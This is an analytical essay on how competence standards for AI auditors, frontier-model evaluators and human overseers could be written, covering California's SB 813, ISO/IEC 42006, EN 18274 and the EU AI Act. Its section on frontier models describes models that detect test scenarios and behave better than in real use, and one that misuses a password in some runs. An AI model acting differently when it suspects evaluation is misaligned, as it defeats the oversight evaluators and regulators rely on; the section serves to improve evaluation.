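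### SB 813 and what an audit is worth in court

Senate Bill 813, signed on the same day, creates a higher tier that auditors can choose to apply for. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives its enacted text. The agency will designate some auditors as independent verification organisations, or IVOs, for "demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks posed by an AI system or model". Applicants must submit their qualifications, the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and any documents the agency needs to check their applications.

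Here competence does matter at the point of entry. The agency must at least consider whether an applicant can assess risks and explain the metrics behind its assessment, and whether it is "employing or otherwise engaging personnel with sufficient technical expertise". How demanding this is will depend mostly on the meaning of "sufficient", which the Act leaves to the criteria due in May 2027. The agency could ask for named certificates, years of experience, a practical test or only a set of CVs. Whatever it chooses, the designation will belong to an organisation, and the engineer whose work strengthened the application could leave a month later. The Act requires a yearly report covering any changes to the application, which may reveal such a departure.

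An IVO may charge the company it assesses at market rates, but it may not accept a fee that depends on the result, and it must stay free of the company's control. The agency must also draw up procedures for suspending or ending a designation that take account of poor adherence to standards, misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, weak documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the organisation's integrity, objectivity or competence. Because the last ground includes competence, the agency could act against an IVO that is honest and independent but repeatedly misses problems.

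SB 813 does not require anyone to hire an IVO or have an audit to develop or use AI in California. The main incentive to do so applies in lawsuits over harm from an AI system, where an audit that followed a standard identified under the Act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". An earlier draft would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care.

Suppose a patient in California sues the maker of a scan reader that missed a torn ligament. The maker can offer its audit as evidence that it was careful, and the court can give that some weight, but the patient can still win. The audit may also help the patient, for example if it reported a weakness in reading scans of older knees that the maker ignored. Mondaq describes the audit mainly as a possible way to reduce liability and notes that the phrase is unclear. The text itself doesn't specify which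 side the evidence should favour.

It also bases the weight on the standard the audit followed, whoever carried it out. As worded, an ordinary registered auditor who followed a recognised standard could produce evidence as relevant as an IVO's. Qualifications would probably matter more in cross-examination, when the other side can ask what qualified the auditor to do the job. A person with a demanding, practical certificate has a better answer than one whose firm merely appears on a register. If courts start to care about the answer, so may insurers and developers, the customers a certificate needs.

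### The proposal to license verifiers

The executive order also told the agency to work with national experts and produce recommendations by 16 November 2026. They were to consider, among other ideas, stationing IVOs inside the laboratories of large developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI models. The four outside experts included Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies AI governance, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. The report came out on the due date, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

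Its main proposal would regulate both AI companies and the organisations that test their systems. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state would also license the testers, and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that officials could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or technical expertise. Licensed organisations would turn the state's standards into testing procedures and, according to UA.News, give regulators their unredacted findings. An organisation that lost its experts could therefore lose the right to do the work, whereas under SB 813 it would risk its special status.

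The experts also asked the state to consider assigning evaluations to verifiers, instead of letting developers choose. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so they can keep working with them. State assignment would weaken that pressure, which a competence test cannot do. But the state would then be responsible for matching each verifier's skills to the system, which is hard to do well without a detailed competence standard.

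A licence is riskiest when few people can meet its requirements. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a December 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin strongly supports the plan but warns that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every laboratory in depth. If the state requires every large developer to hire one of a handful of licensed organisations, those organisations can charge what they like and developers will face long waits. The state could ease the shortage by lowering the standard, but the licence would then show little about the holder's competence. It could instead license narrow tasks first, such as testing whether a company's emergency shutdown works, and widen the scope as more evaluators qualify.

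The case for a licence is even weaker for ordinary audits. Nobody has yet shown that an examination for AI auditors identifies the good ones, and a licence that depends on a bad examination would exclude competent people while reassuring everyone else. California's approach of opening a register first and allowing competence rules to follow later is more defensible for these audits, provided that the agency writes the rules. The argument for moving faster is stronger for frontier models, because a missed fault could hurt many people who had no part in choosing the auditor. The November recommendations cover only such catastrophic risks, so auditors of recruitment tools would stay under AB 1405 even if the legislature adopted every recommendation.

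None of this is law yet. Legislators return on 7 December 2026, and Wiblin explains that an act they pass in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, a month after the register is due to open. An urgency measure would take effect on signature but needs a two-thirds majority in both houses. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority but takes effect about three months after the session ends.

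### Federal proposals and the White House accord

At the federal level there is less law and more disagreement about whom it should bind. Fathom, which promotes the independent verification organisation (IVO) model, describes its version in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The government would set outcome-based safety standards and license expert organisations, which would compete to verify AI systems against them. Verifiers would need a licence, but developers could choose whether to take part. Those that did would get a signal that others trust and more certainty about their legal position.

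*Check Before Launch*, a paper from the Washington think tank Third Way, calls for compulsory vetting of developers' frontier models before release, either by IVOs or by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If CAISI did the vetting, the question of certification would largely become one of whom it hires. If IVOs did it, Third Way thinks they would still depend on a properly funded CAISI, which it describes as understaffed. A public body that lacks technical staff will find it hard to judge whether an IVO has enough.

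The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't define who is a qualified assessor, as Desai complained. This may be tolerable for a year or two among a few large developers that know the good evaluators personally, but it would be a poor model for hospitals and employers, which don't know them. The parties could easily narrow the gap without an act of Congress by agreeing to accept only assessors that meet a published standard. California's criteria for IVOs, due in May 2027, could serve as that standard if they turn out to test assessors' competence.

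### Legal forms for overseers

The California laws don't cover overseers. A recruiter who approves shortlists for an employer isn't assessing AI on behalf of a third party, so AB 1405 doesn't apply. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the deployer judges whether an overseer is competent.

A government that wanted to require certification could do so easily in medicine, where doctors already need a licence. The regulator could require doctors to pass a practical test before using scan-reading software and enforce the rule through its existing disciplinary procedures. Most recruiters hold no licence, so a similar rule for them would mean licensing a whole occupation for the sake of one tool. A simpler rule would forbid employers to use the tool unless a certified person oversees it. Inspectors could then visit one employer instead of dozens of recruiters, but if the only certified recruiter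 resigned, the employer would have to stop using the tool until someone else was certified.

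## Writing the competence standard for auditors

Before California's agency can designate its first verification organisation, it has to decide what counts as "sufficient technical expertise". Anyone who certifies individual auditors has to make the same decision. It is better to start with what an audit involves and then work out what the auditor must be able to do. A list of subjects, such as machine learning, law, ethics and statistics, is easy to agree on, but it doesn't show how much statistics an auditor needs, or what for.

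### From the audit to the auditor

"AI audit" can refer to quite different jobs, even for a single recruitment tool. An auditor might review how the maker manages its AI work, measure whether the tool shortlists men and women at different rates, or check the maker's paperwork against the AI Act. These jobs share little beyond interviewing and report-writing. A standard for all "AI auditors" has to be vague to cover them, so the writer should first name one kind of audit and the kind of conclusion the auditor must reach.

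The next step is to list the tasks. Each should produce something another person can inspect, such as a data request, a table of results or a paragraph in the report. "Consider fairness" doesn't qualify, because an auditor can do it without producing anything.

The writer then works out what knowledge and skill each task needs, and includes an item only if they can name a task that would go wrong without it. Dan Howl, head of policy at BCS, suggested that people in AI assurance need a basic grasp of statistics and Bayesian probability, the mathematics of revising an estimate as evidence arrives. He was quoted in *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, an article from ICAEW, the English chartered accountants' institute. Whether an auditor needs the Bayesian part depends on the audit. An auditor who only compares shortlisting rates can manage without it, but one who checks a tool for detecting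 forged CVs can't. Suppose 1 in 100 applicants sends a forged CV, and the tool catches 90 per cent of forgeries but also flags 5 per cent of honest CVs. Among 1,000 applicants, it will flag 9 forgers and about 50 honest people. An auditor who can't work that out may praise a tool that mostly flags honest people.

Last, the writer decides which skills each auditor must have and which the team can share. One member can hold a skill for the whole team if the others can tell when they need that person's help. Steps that require interdependent judgements should stay with one person. For example, calculating shortlisting rates requires choosing how to group the applicants, and a poor grouping can reverse the result.

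### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires

ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), contains the most detailed international rules on the competence of AI auditors. It covers bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, and it adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems of any kind. Its requirements apply to certification bodies, so individuals can't be certified against it, but much of it describes what auditors must know.

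India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB) reproduces these duties in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, an April 2026 form for certification bodies seeking accreditation. The form lists the general and AI-specific clauses together. For each clause, the applicant names the document that meets the requirement, and NABCB's assessors record a yes or no with comments.

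The clause on generic technical competence requires the certification body to define the knowledge and skills needed for each function, including reviewing audit reports and deciding on certificates. The certification body must also set criteria for the client's "technical area", which can be a type of AI such as image recognition, a use such as fraud detection, or both. The clause on specific technical competence then divides the required knowledge between individual auditors and the team.

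| Subject | Every auditor | The team between them |
|---|---|---|
| The management standard | ISO/IEC 42001 and the other documents the scheme uses | Every control in its annex, and how organisations put the controls into practice |
| AI | General concepts and the life cycle of an AI system | Algorithms, machine learning and data science |
| Risk | Risks in the client's sector | Risk and impact assessment, data quality and bias |
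| Law | Nothing specific | Legal obligations that apply to AI |
| The client's sector | Its terms, processes, technologies and usual practices | Its codes of conduct for trustworthy AI, and software development |
| Harm | Nothing specific | Tracing signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system responsible |

Every auditor must also be able to apply knowledge of AI, management systems and auditing. According to a note, one person may not have all the competences an audit needs. ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025) makes the same point about the mix of technical, legal, ethical and auditing skills. An auditor working alone must still have them all, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the audit team to have every competence the audit calls for.

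The division is sensible but has two weaknesses. Bias and machine learning are in the team column, so a team can meet the requirement with one specialist. The other members must know general AI concepts, but that may not be enough for them to notice when to consult the specialist. The standard also leaves the depth of knowledge to the certification body. One body could accept a morning's reading as "knowledge of bias" while another expects its auditors to calculate bias measures themselves, and both could point to a written criterion on the Indian form. ISO/IEC 17021-1 does require a body to show that its methods of evaluating people are effective, which gives a determined assessor a reason to ask for more than the document.

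### Years, hours and outside experts

ISO/IEC 42006 is much more exact about experience. The certification body must ensure that each auditor has:

- education or training equivalent to university level
- at least four years' full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems
- at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems
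- at least ten audit days, or three management system audits, in the past five years
- up-to-date knowledge, maintained through professional development and further audits.

The body must also show that auditors hold recognised qualifications specific to AI management systems. The clause does not specify which qualifications count, so anyone who can persuade accreditors to recognise a certificate has a ready market for it.

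These figures are easy to check and keep out complete beginners, but they are poor evidence of skill. Someone could meet the second requirement with four years on a help desk and one year buying AI software, without ever examining how a model behaves. In a new field, even team leaders may have little AI experience. A leader needs experience from audits supervised by someone who has conducted at least three audits against ISO/IEC 42001. For up to two years after the year of publication, however, taking part in three information security audits can substitute for taking part in three AI audits.

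ISO/IEC 17021-1 partly compensates by requiring a competent evaluator to watch a new auditor conduct an audit. The evaluator can see whether the auditor asks good questions and follows up odd answers, but faults that neither of them notices will not affect the assessment.

A certification body can fill gaps by bringing in outside auditors and technical experts. They must agree in writing to its rules on confidentiality and impartiality, and disclose any past or present relationship with an organisation they may have to audit. Outside auditors work as members of the audit team. Technical experts advise but may not act as auditors, and an auditor must direct and accompany them. The certification body decides case by case what qualifies an expert.

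This arrangement puts the auditor in charge of someone who may understand the system far better. If an expert in language models doubts a client's claim to have removed bias from its training data, the auditor has to understand the objection well enough to turn it into a finding against a specific requirement. Otherwise the objection will never reach the report. A competence standard should therefore list using an expert as a separate task with its own evidence, such as a written question to the expert and a finding that follows from the answer.

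### What an audit can pass without testing

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, auditors must gather evidence by interviewing people, observing work, and reviewing documents and records. They may use other methods, but the rules do not require them to run the client's AI system or measure its output. In the main stage of an ISO/IEC 42006 audit, auditors check that the management system works in practice and that the client follows its own policies, objectives and procedures.

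If the recruitment tool's maker has a policy of checking shortlisting rates every quarter, the auditors can ask for the last four checks and interview the person who did them. A careful auditor might notice that the checks use the wrong data, but the auditors can follow every rule and still not know whether the tool marks down women. The certificate also doesn't show that the maker obeys the law, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 states that a management system audit is not a legal compliance audit.

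This is acceptable in a standard for management audits, and the certificate must state that it doesn't authorise the holder to label its products as certified. It is a mistake, though, to use the standard's competence rules for a different job. Esther Mallowah, who heads technology policy at ICAEW and sits on the British Standards Institution's AI committee, warns that people sometimes assume the standard covers every kind of AI audit.

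The standard has useful rules on access to information. Before the audit, the client must report anything it can't show the audit team, which may include source code and raw data. The certification body then decides whether it can audit adequately without that material, and must refuse to go ahead if it can't. Bias auditors have to make the same decision, and it takes skill.

The British Standards Institution sells a service closer to a bias audit. According to the UK government, the institution's algorithm auditing and dataset testing service assesses models and data directly and uses ISO/IEC 24027 to standardise how it measures bias. ISO/IEC 42006 includes the same document as something the team should know about, but the testing service needs someone to carry out the method. A competence standard needs to distinguish between knowing about a method and being able to use it.

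### The European standard for AI ethicists

The European standard EN 18274 sets out competence requirements for professional AI ethicists. It took effect in Estonia on 17 August 2026, according to its entry in the national standards catalogue (EVS, *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists*, 2026). The entry does not link the standard to any EU directive or regulation.

CEN's September 2025 draft of the standard, *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists*, divided competence into knowledge, skills and attitudes. It defined an attitude as a consistent and demonstrable approach to work that reflects the values expected of a professional. Each of the 11 competences had a table of intended outcomes, required knowledge and required skills. Attitudes applied to all 11, so the draft listed them once at the end, as recommendations.

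The draft's definition of competence suits auditors because it requires a demonstrated ability to achieve "observable results". But the draft let candidates demonstrate knowledge through qualifications and experience, which a CV already lists. It also set no levels of proficiency, although it was meant to be the basis for a certification scheme, so whoever builds that scheme will have to decide what level is required to pass.

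An auditor's attitudes matter more than the ISO table suggests, since an auditor may know exactly which file to request but give up after the client's second excuse. An examiner would learn very little by asking about persistence, because every candidate knows the right answer. The standard could instead require actions that can be checked, such as recording each refused request and stating in the report how the refusal limits the conclusion.

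The draft includes a competence in ethics-based auditing, but an AI ethicist is not an auditor. The draft describes ethicists mainly as advisers who help an organisation develop its guidelines and put them into practice. Someone who did that for the recruitment tool's maker and then audited the result would be judging their own work. The Skills Framework for the Information Age (SFIA), a widely used description of IT jobs, explicitly separates the two roles. In its *Illustrative levelled role archetypes for AI Assurance / AI Governance Role Archetypes*, the independent auditor does not design, implement or operate AI systems or the frameworks that govern them.

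SFIA also supplies the levels that the CEN draft omitted. At level 4, an auditor works under direction and reviews evidence against set criteria. At level 5, the auditor plans and leads audits and judges whether controls work. At level 6, the auditor decides the organisation's overall approach to auditing AI. Each level has "key signals", such as identifying control gaps or reporting findings in line with audit standards. These signals are closer to observable evidence than a list of subjects is, but none explicitly requires the auditor to run the system. CEN-CENELEC's *A new CEN Workshop Agreement to support AI skills and professionalism* (2026) announced CWA 18398, which links AI roles to types of education and levels of proficiency. It should help the writer of a competence standard describe jobs consistently, but the pass mark for auditors has to be based on audits.

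### The unfinished UK framework

In its first year, the UK consortium led by BCS must develop a framework defining the skills and knowledge that AI assurance requires, taking account of frameworks in cybersecurity, data science and internal audit. The trade association techUK, which runs the consortium's industry advisory group, wrote in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that the framework would map good practice across different assurance roles. According to techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, the consortium is driving work on the profession, but neither techUK nor BCS sets out any framework content to compare with ISO's.

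Research by the UK government and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, is the best guide to what the standard may contain. The research found that all auditors need to understand risks and how to reduce them, regulatory and ethical compliance, and the sector they work in. Governance auditors need more leadership and strategy skills, while technical auditors need a deeper understanding of complex systems. All must be able to judge a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance.

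ISO/IEC 42006 lets an audit team divide knowledge of the law and of risk assessment among its members, but the UK research treats both as essential for every auditor. The UK position is better if every auditor only has to recognise a legal problem, but unrealistic if every auditor has to be able to resolve one. A framework writer could avoid the ambiguity by listing "recognise and refer" and "resolve" as separate requirements.

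The UK research also suggests how certificates held by individuals could help show whether a team is competent. A scheme could certify everyone in a common core plus a governance or technical specialism, which the certificate would name. A client could then see, for example, that a team of three governance specialists has nobody to test the tool.

### A hiring tool's selection rates

To check a hiring tool for bias, for example, an auditor has to find out whether the tool shortlists women and men at different rates, and what any difference means. The selection rate is the share of applicants in a group whom the tool shortlists. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives a ratio, which is 1 if the rates are equal. US employment guidelines of 1978 introduced a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

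Suppose two employers each used the tool to fill driving and clerical jobs and received 3,000 applications. The figures are invented.

| Employer | Job | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Driver | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 1.00 |
| A | Clerk | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 1.00 |
| A | Both jobs | 300 of 2,000 (15%) | 110 of 1,000 (11%) | 0.73 |
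| B | Driver | 216 of 1,800 (12%) | 12 of 200 (6%) | 0.50 |
| B | Clerk | 40 of 200 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 1.00 |
| B | Both jobs | 256 of 2,000 (12.8%) | 172 of 1,000 (17.2%) | 1.34 |

An auditor who looks only at the totals gets both employers wrong. Employer A appears to have a problem, and a standard significance test seems to confirm it, since chance would produce a gap that large only about 3 times in 1,000. Yet within each job the tool shortlisted men and women at the same rate. The totals differ because most women applied for the clerical jobs, where the tool shortlisted a smaller share of applicants. At employer B the totals favour women, but the tool shortlisted women for driving jobs at half the rate of men. Chance would produce a gap that large about once in 90 times.

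Even the figures for each job don't show whether the tool is biased. The women who applied to employer B may have been less likely than the men to hold the right driving licence. Equal rates can also hide bias if the women were better qualified than the men. The auditor should report the gap in driving jobs and propose a further test, such as comparing applicants with the same licence and experience, or changing only the details in a CV that indicate sex and checking whether the score changes.

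The data can mislead in other ways. If the recruiter added ten women to the shortlist by hand, the final list makes the tool look fairer than it is, so the auditor needs the tool's own output before any edits. Some applicants will not have stated their sex, and the auditor has to check whether counting them as men or women could change the result. Small numbers are especially misleading. If the tool shortlists 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.67, but shortlisting one more woman would make the rates equal.

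From this the writer can derive what the auditor needs to know, including what the tool's output file contains, why combined groups can mislead, how much rates vary by chance, and which groups the audit's criteria cover. The auditor must also be able to request the right data, choose the breakdown, calculate the rates and explain their limits. One person should have all of this knowledge and skill, because each choice affects the next. But an employment lawyer can decide whether an unexplained gap breaks the law, and someone who knows haulage can judge whether the licence requirement is reasonable.

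### Repairing a vague statement

A typical first draft of the competence statement might read "Understands AI bias and can assess the fairness of recruitment systems." An examiner can't observe understanding, a candidate can "assess" a system without reaching a result, and two people can agree on the statement while disagreeing about what fairness means. A candidate who talks fluently about discrimination would seem to satisfy it.

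A better version describes what the auditor receives, does and hands over:

> Given a recruitment tool's raw output and the audit's stated criteria, the auditor calculates selection rates by group for each job and overall, identifies gaps that chance or missing data could explain, and reports which conclusions the figures support and what further testing is needed.

The standard can then list the evidence that would satisfy an examiner:

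- a data request that specifies each applicant's group, job and score, and the tool's shortlist before any human changes
- a working file from which a second person can reproduce every rate
- a finding that identifies the gap in employer B's driving jobs and does not accuse employer A's tool on the basis of the total
- a note of missing data and its possible effect.

The third item penalises false alarms as well as misses. Without it, a candidate could pass by reporting bias in everything. The standard should set limits for both kinds of error, and the examiner can then decide how to test them.

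The ability to match a finding to a criterion may also deserve its own statement in the standard. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes a training framework that turns four competencies into tasks: spotting an ethical issue, linking it to a requirement, choosing a measure to address it, and reasoning about conflicts between requirements. Linking an issue to a requirement might seem intuitive, but participants in early pilots had difficulty with it. One concern can also fall under several requirements. Profiling employees' behaviour, for instance, may raise questions of privacy, fairness, transparency or human control. Two competent auditors could therefore find the same fault and classify it differently, which is a good reason to make the audit's criteria explicit before the work starts.

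### What frontier models add

The hiring tool's auditor can assume that the software treats a test CV like any other, but evaluators of frontier models can't assume the same of a model. It may detect signs that a situation is artificial, such as a fictional company with a suspiciously tidy file system, and behave better than it would in real use. An evaluator who misses this may report good behaviour that occurs only in the test.

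A competence standard for these evaluators needs tasks that bias auditors don't have. One is to check the model's answers, and its written reasoning where available, for signs that it suspects a test. Another is to change the clues that might reveal the test and see whether the model's behaviour changes too. Suppose a model misuses a password in 2 of 200 runs, then in 14 of 200 after the evaluator makes the scenario more realistic. The evaluator should report both rates, 1 and 7 per cent, and avoid presenting 7 per cent as the true rate, because the model may still have suspected a test in some runs.

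"Recognises evaluation awareness" would be as vague as the first draft on bias. A usable statement would require the evaluator to mark the passages in a set of transcripts where the model treats the task as a test, design a version of the task with fewer clues that it is a test, and explain how the difference limits the conclusion. The examiner should include transcripts with no such passages, because some candidates will mark suspicion where there is none. Passing would show that the evaluator can find suspicion when the model expresses it. A model can also act on a suspicion it never writes down, so the standard should bar evaluators from concluding that a model was unaware because its transcripts show no suspicion.

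Evaluators also have to distinguish between a model that lacks an ability and one whose ability they failed to elicit. A model may fail at a hacking task because it lacks the skill, because it had poor tools or instructions, or because it refused. An evaluator who mistakes the other causes for a lack of skill will understate the danger. The observable evidence of this competence is a log showing what the evaluator changed after each failure, and a conclusion no stronger than those attempts justify. Judging the result may require a security specialist, but the evaluator must know when to consult one.

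These skills depend heavily on access. A developer may withhold a model's reasoning, and Prégent and Grinbaum point out that monitoring that reasoning can create cybersecurity concerns. Evaluators who didn't see the reasoning should say so and narrow their conclusions.

The details will also go out of date faster than anything in the hiring example. The CEN draft aimed for competences that stay valid as technology and job titles change. An evaluator's standard can do the same if it keeps the competence statement general and puts the current clues, tools and sample transcripts in an annex. The annex can then change every few months without anyone renegotiating the standard.

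## Writing the competence standard for people who oversee AI in use

Overseers often have minutes to make a decision, while auditors have weeks, so the competence standard for overseers has to describe how someone handles one output after another in ordinary working conditions.

The writer can still start from tasks and work back to the knowledge they require. In the EU, Article 14(4) of the AI Act lists five abilities the writer can start from.

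### Five legal abilities and what they look like at work

The text that the European Commission reproduces requires only that the provider supply the system so that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things. An AI system that reads scans could meet that rule in a hospital where no doctor can do any of the five. The list becomes a draft competence standard once the writer turns each ability into something an examiner can observe.

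| Ability in Article 14(4) | What a doctor using a scan reader would do |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Pick out the scans that fall outside the software's intended use, and report a run of odd results |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Reject planted wrong findings, including some that the software displays with high confidence, and keep the right ones |
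| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Explain what the score and the highlighted region mean for this patient |
| (d) Decide not to use the output, or disregard, override or reverse it | Record a different finding with a reason, and correct a report that has already gone out |
| (e) Intervene or stop the system | Halt the software by the agreed procedure and carry on reading scans without it |

The row on automation bias deliberately goes beyond the legal text, which requires only awareness, because a doctor who can define automation bias may still accept a wrong finding from an AI system. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how hard the awareness duty would be to enforce. It also argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects two causes of the bias, the design of the system and the setting in which people use it.

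Behaviour is easier to check than awareness. In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), suggests that providers build a "forced error" mode into their systems, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see how people respond. In the agency's example of an insulin pump, the software proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor must notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right dose. An examiner can score those actions separately, which is useful because a doctor who spots the error may still enter another wrong dose. AESIA confines the mode to test environments, since a planted error in live use could cause a real one. A hospital that wants to plant errors in daily work would need someone to intercept them before they reach a patient's record.

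As with auditors, the standard has to limit false alarms as well as misses. Suppose the software answers a yes-or-no question on 100 scans and gets 10 wrong. One doctor rejects 9 of the wrong answers and 2 of the 90 right ones, which leaves 3 mistakes. A second doctor also rejects 9 wrong answers but rejects 30 right ones too, which leaves 31 mistakes, about three times as many as the software would have made alone. The two limits needn't be equal, because an untreated tear and an unnecessary operation do different amounts of harm.

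"Override" also covers several acts, and one exercise would not test them all. A draft European standard on human oversight has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and on moving the system to a safe state, according to the contents list in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards institute. A recruiter might disregard a ranking by reading the applications in another order, override it by moving a rejected applicant onto the shortlist, and reverse it by withdrawing a rejection email. Only reversing it requires the recruiter to know what the software has already done. The public comment period closed on 7 October 2026, as DIN notes, so the clauses may change.

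The ability to stop an AI system includes handling what happens next. If a doctor halts the software that proposes insulin doses, the patient still needs insulin. AESIA wants every system to have an immediate shutdown that is compatible with a continuity plan that lets the work recover. Evidence of this ability should therefore include the minutes after the stop, when somebody has to do the job by hand.

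### Personnel, signals and authority

Few people at work will need all five abilities to the same depth. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for dividing them up. The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers in computing, psychology, law and neighbouring fields, and it distinguishes at least three layers of oversight. People in the real-time layer correct individual outputs. Those in the systemic layer watch results over weeks and have the system retrained or its use restricted. Compliance staff enforce legal and contractual duties.

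One worked example is software that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. A radiologist overrides a wrong reading and changes the report. A clinical safety officer reviews patterns across many patients, a governance committee can limit the software to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead can suspend it. If an update raised the share of bleeds the software misses from 4 to 8 per cent, a radiologist who sees ten bleeds a month would still expect it to miss less than one a month and could not notice the change. The safety officer could notice it from results across many patients, without being able to read a scan.

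If a hospital wrote one standard for all its "AI overseers", it would either require radiologists to spot trends they cannot see from the reading room or fail to require the safety officer to spot them. It is better to write a standard for each position that includes what people in the other positions need from it. The radiologist's standard would include reporting an odd result to the right person even after correcting it, because the safety officer's figures depend on such reports.

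The framework comes with a template in which an organisation records the signals that reach each group of overseers, along with the overseers' abilities, authority, responsibilities and goals. Filling it in shows which problems a competence standard can solve. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring succeeds when the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Training can improve noticing and interpreting, but it can't help an overseer notice a warning that the interface doesn't display. The standard should state the signals it assumes, for example "given the scan, the software's finding and score, the patient's history and five minutes". A deployer that gives doctors one minute and no patient history can then see that the certificate doesn't cover its arrangements.

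Authority works in a similar way. In the framework, an overseer's capability to intervene depends on permission, skill, willingness to act, a correct grasp of the situation and coordination with others. A standard can't grant permission, but it can require overseers to know where theirs ends. This requirement is easy to forget, though it is simple to test. For example, a radiologist who may reject a finding but may not switch off the software should be able to name and reach the person who can.

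When two people share oversight, the standard should include a separate requirement for coordination. Gaube and colleagues applied their template to a hiring system with two designated overseers and found a risk that, because they shared responsibility, neither would act. This risk came from adding a second overseer, even a competent one, so testing each person individually would not reveal it.

### Why knowing the field is different from knowing the system

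Overseers need to know their field well enough to recognize a right answer, and they need to know how the particular product goes wrong. A radiologist acquires the field knowledge over years of practice. Knowledge of the product's failures comes mostly from its maker and from records of how the software performs on site.

If a patient moves during a scan and the software mistakes the blur for a torn ligament, a radiologist can see that the ligament is intact, but an engineer who knows every detail of the model can't. If the software's maker tested it only on adults and the patient is 12, the finding may look plausible, and a radiologist won't think to distrust it unless someone has told them about the restriction.

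Interpreting a score can require both kinds of knowledge. Suppose the software flags 90 per cent of torn ligaments and wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound ones. In a sports clinic where half the patients have a tear, nine flags in ten are right. In a general clinic where 1 patient in 20 has one, only about one flag in three is right. A doctor who moves between the clinics should treat the flags very differently, even though the software and the doctor's medical skill are the same. To do that, the doctor needs the error rates, which the maker can supply, and needs to know how common tears are among the clinic's patients.

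Gaube and colleagues likewise assign developers to check technical functions against benchmarks and domain experts to judge outputs in context. They add that overseers increasingly need some technical competence too, including an understanding of how models behave and fail. When they completed their template for real uses, detailed answers required people who do the job as well as people who know the technology and its governance. Writing a standard will probably require the same mix of expertise. A panel of radiologists may not know which failures to list without help from the software's maker, who in turn may not know which ones matter.

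A generic AI course supplies neither kind of knowledge in full. It can explain what machine learning is, that models make confident mistakes and that people over-trust them. This is useful preparation, because a doctor who already understands error rates will make more sense of the maker's figures. But the course teaches no anatomy, and its author can't describe the failures of a product that the hospital hasn't bought yet. AESIA recommends much more specific training, covering the design measures built into the particular system, the interface for monitoring it, and the organisation's own procedures for governing it and managing its risks. The agency also wants an evaluation afterwards.

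Field knowledge can also fade. Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it, because they practice less and get too little feedback on their mistakes. A standard that accepts a 15-year-old specialist qualification as proof of field knowledge does not account for this loss. The standard should require doctors to do some work without the software, so that the examiner can see what they would have concluded alone.

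Regulators, professional colleges and international agencies have relied on an existing licence, added AI training to a profession, or created a new role to find or produce people with the necessary knowledge.

### Borrowing a licence: doctors who decide insurance claims

American health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before agreeing to pay for it, and they increasingly use software in the process. Several states have responded by reserving part of the decision for a licensed clinician. California's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), which took effect in January 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", may decide whether care is medically necessary. The reviewer must consider the treating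 provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

California took this competence requirement from its existing insurance law, which used nearly the same words for human reviewers. The 2024 Act extended them to cases where software is involved. Reusing the wording made the rule quick to write and easy to understand, but it also means that the state tests nothing new. The medical board checks the licence, and the insurer judges whether a given physician is competent in, say, knee surgery.

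Washington's version, *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (Washington State Legislature, 2026), took effect in June 2026. Only a licensed physician or health professional working within their scope of practice may refuse a request on medical grounds. The refusal must state the credentials, board certifications and specialties of the provider who had clinical oversight of the decision, so a surgeon can see if, for example, a dermatologist turned down a knee operation. California requires the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, which lets the surgeon argue the case but might not reveal the reviewer's specialty.

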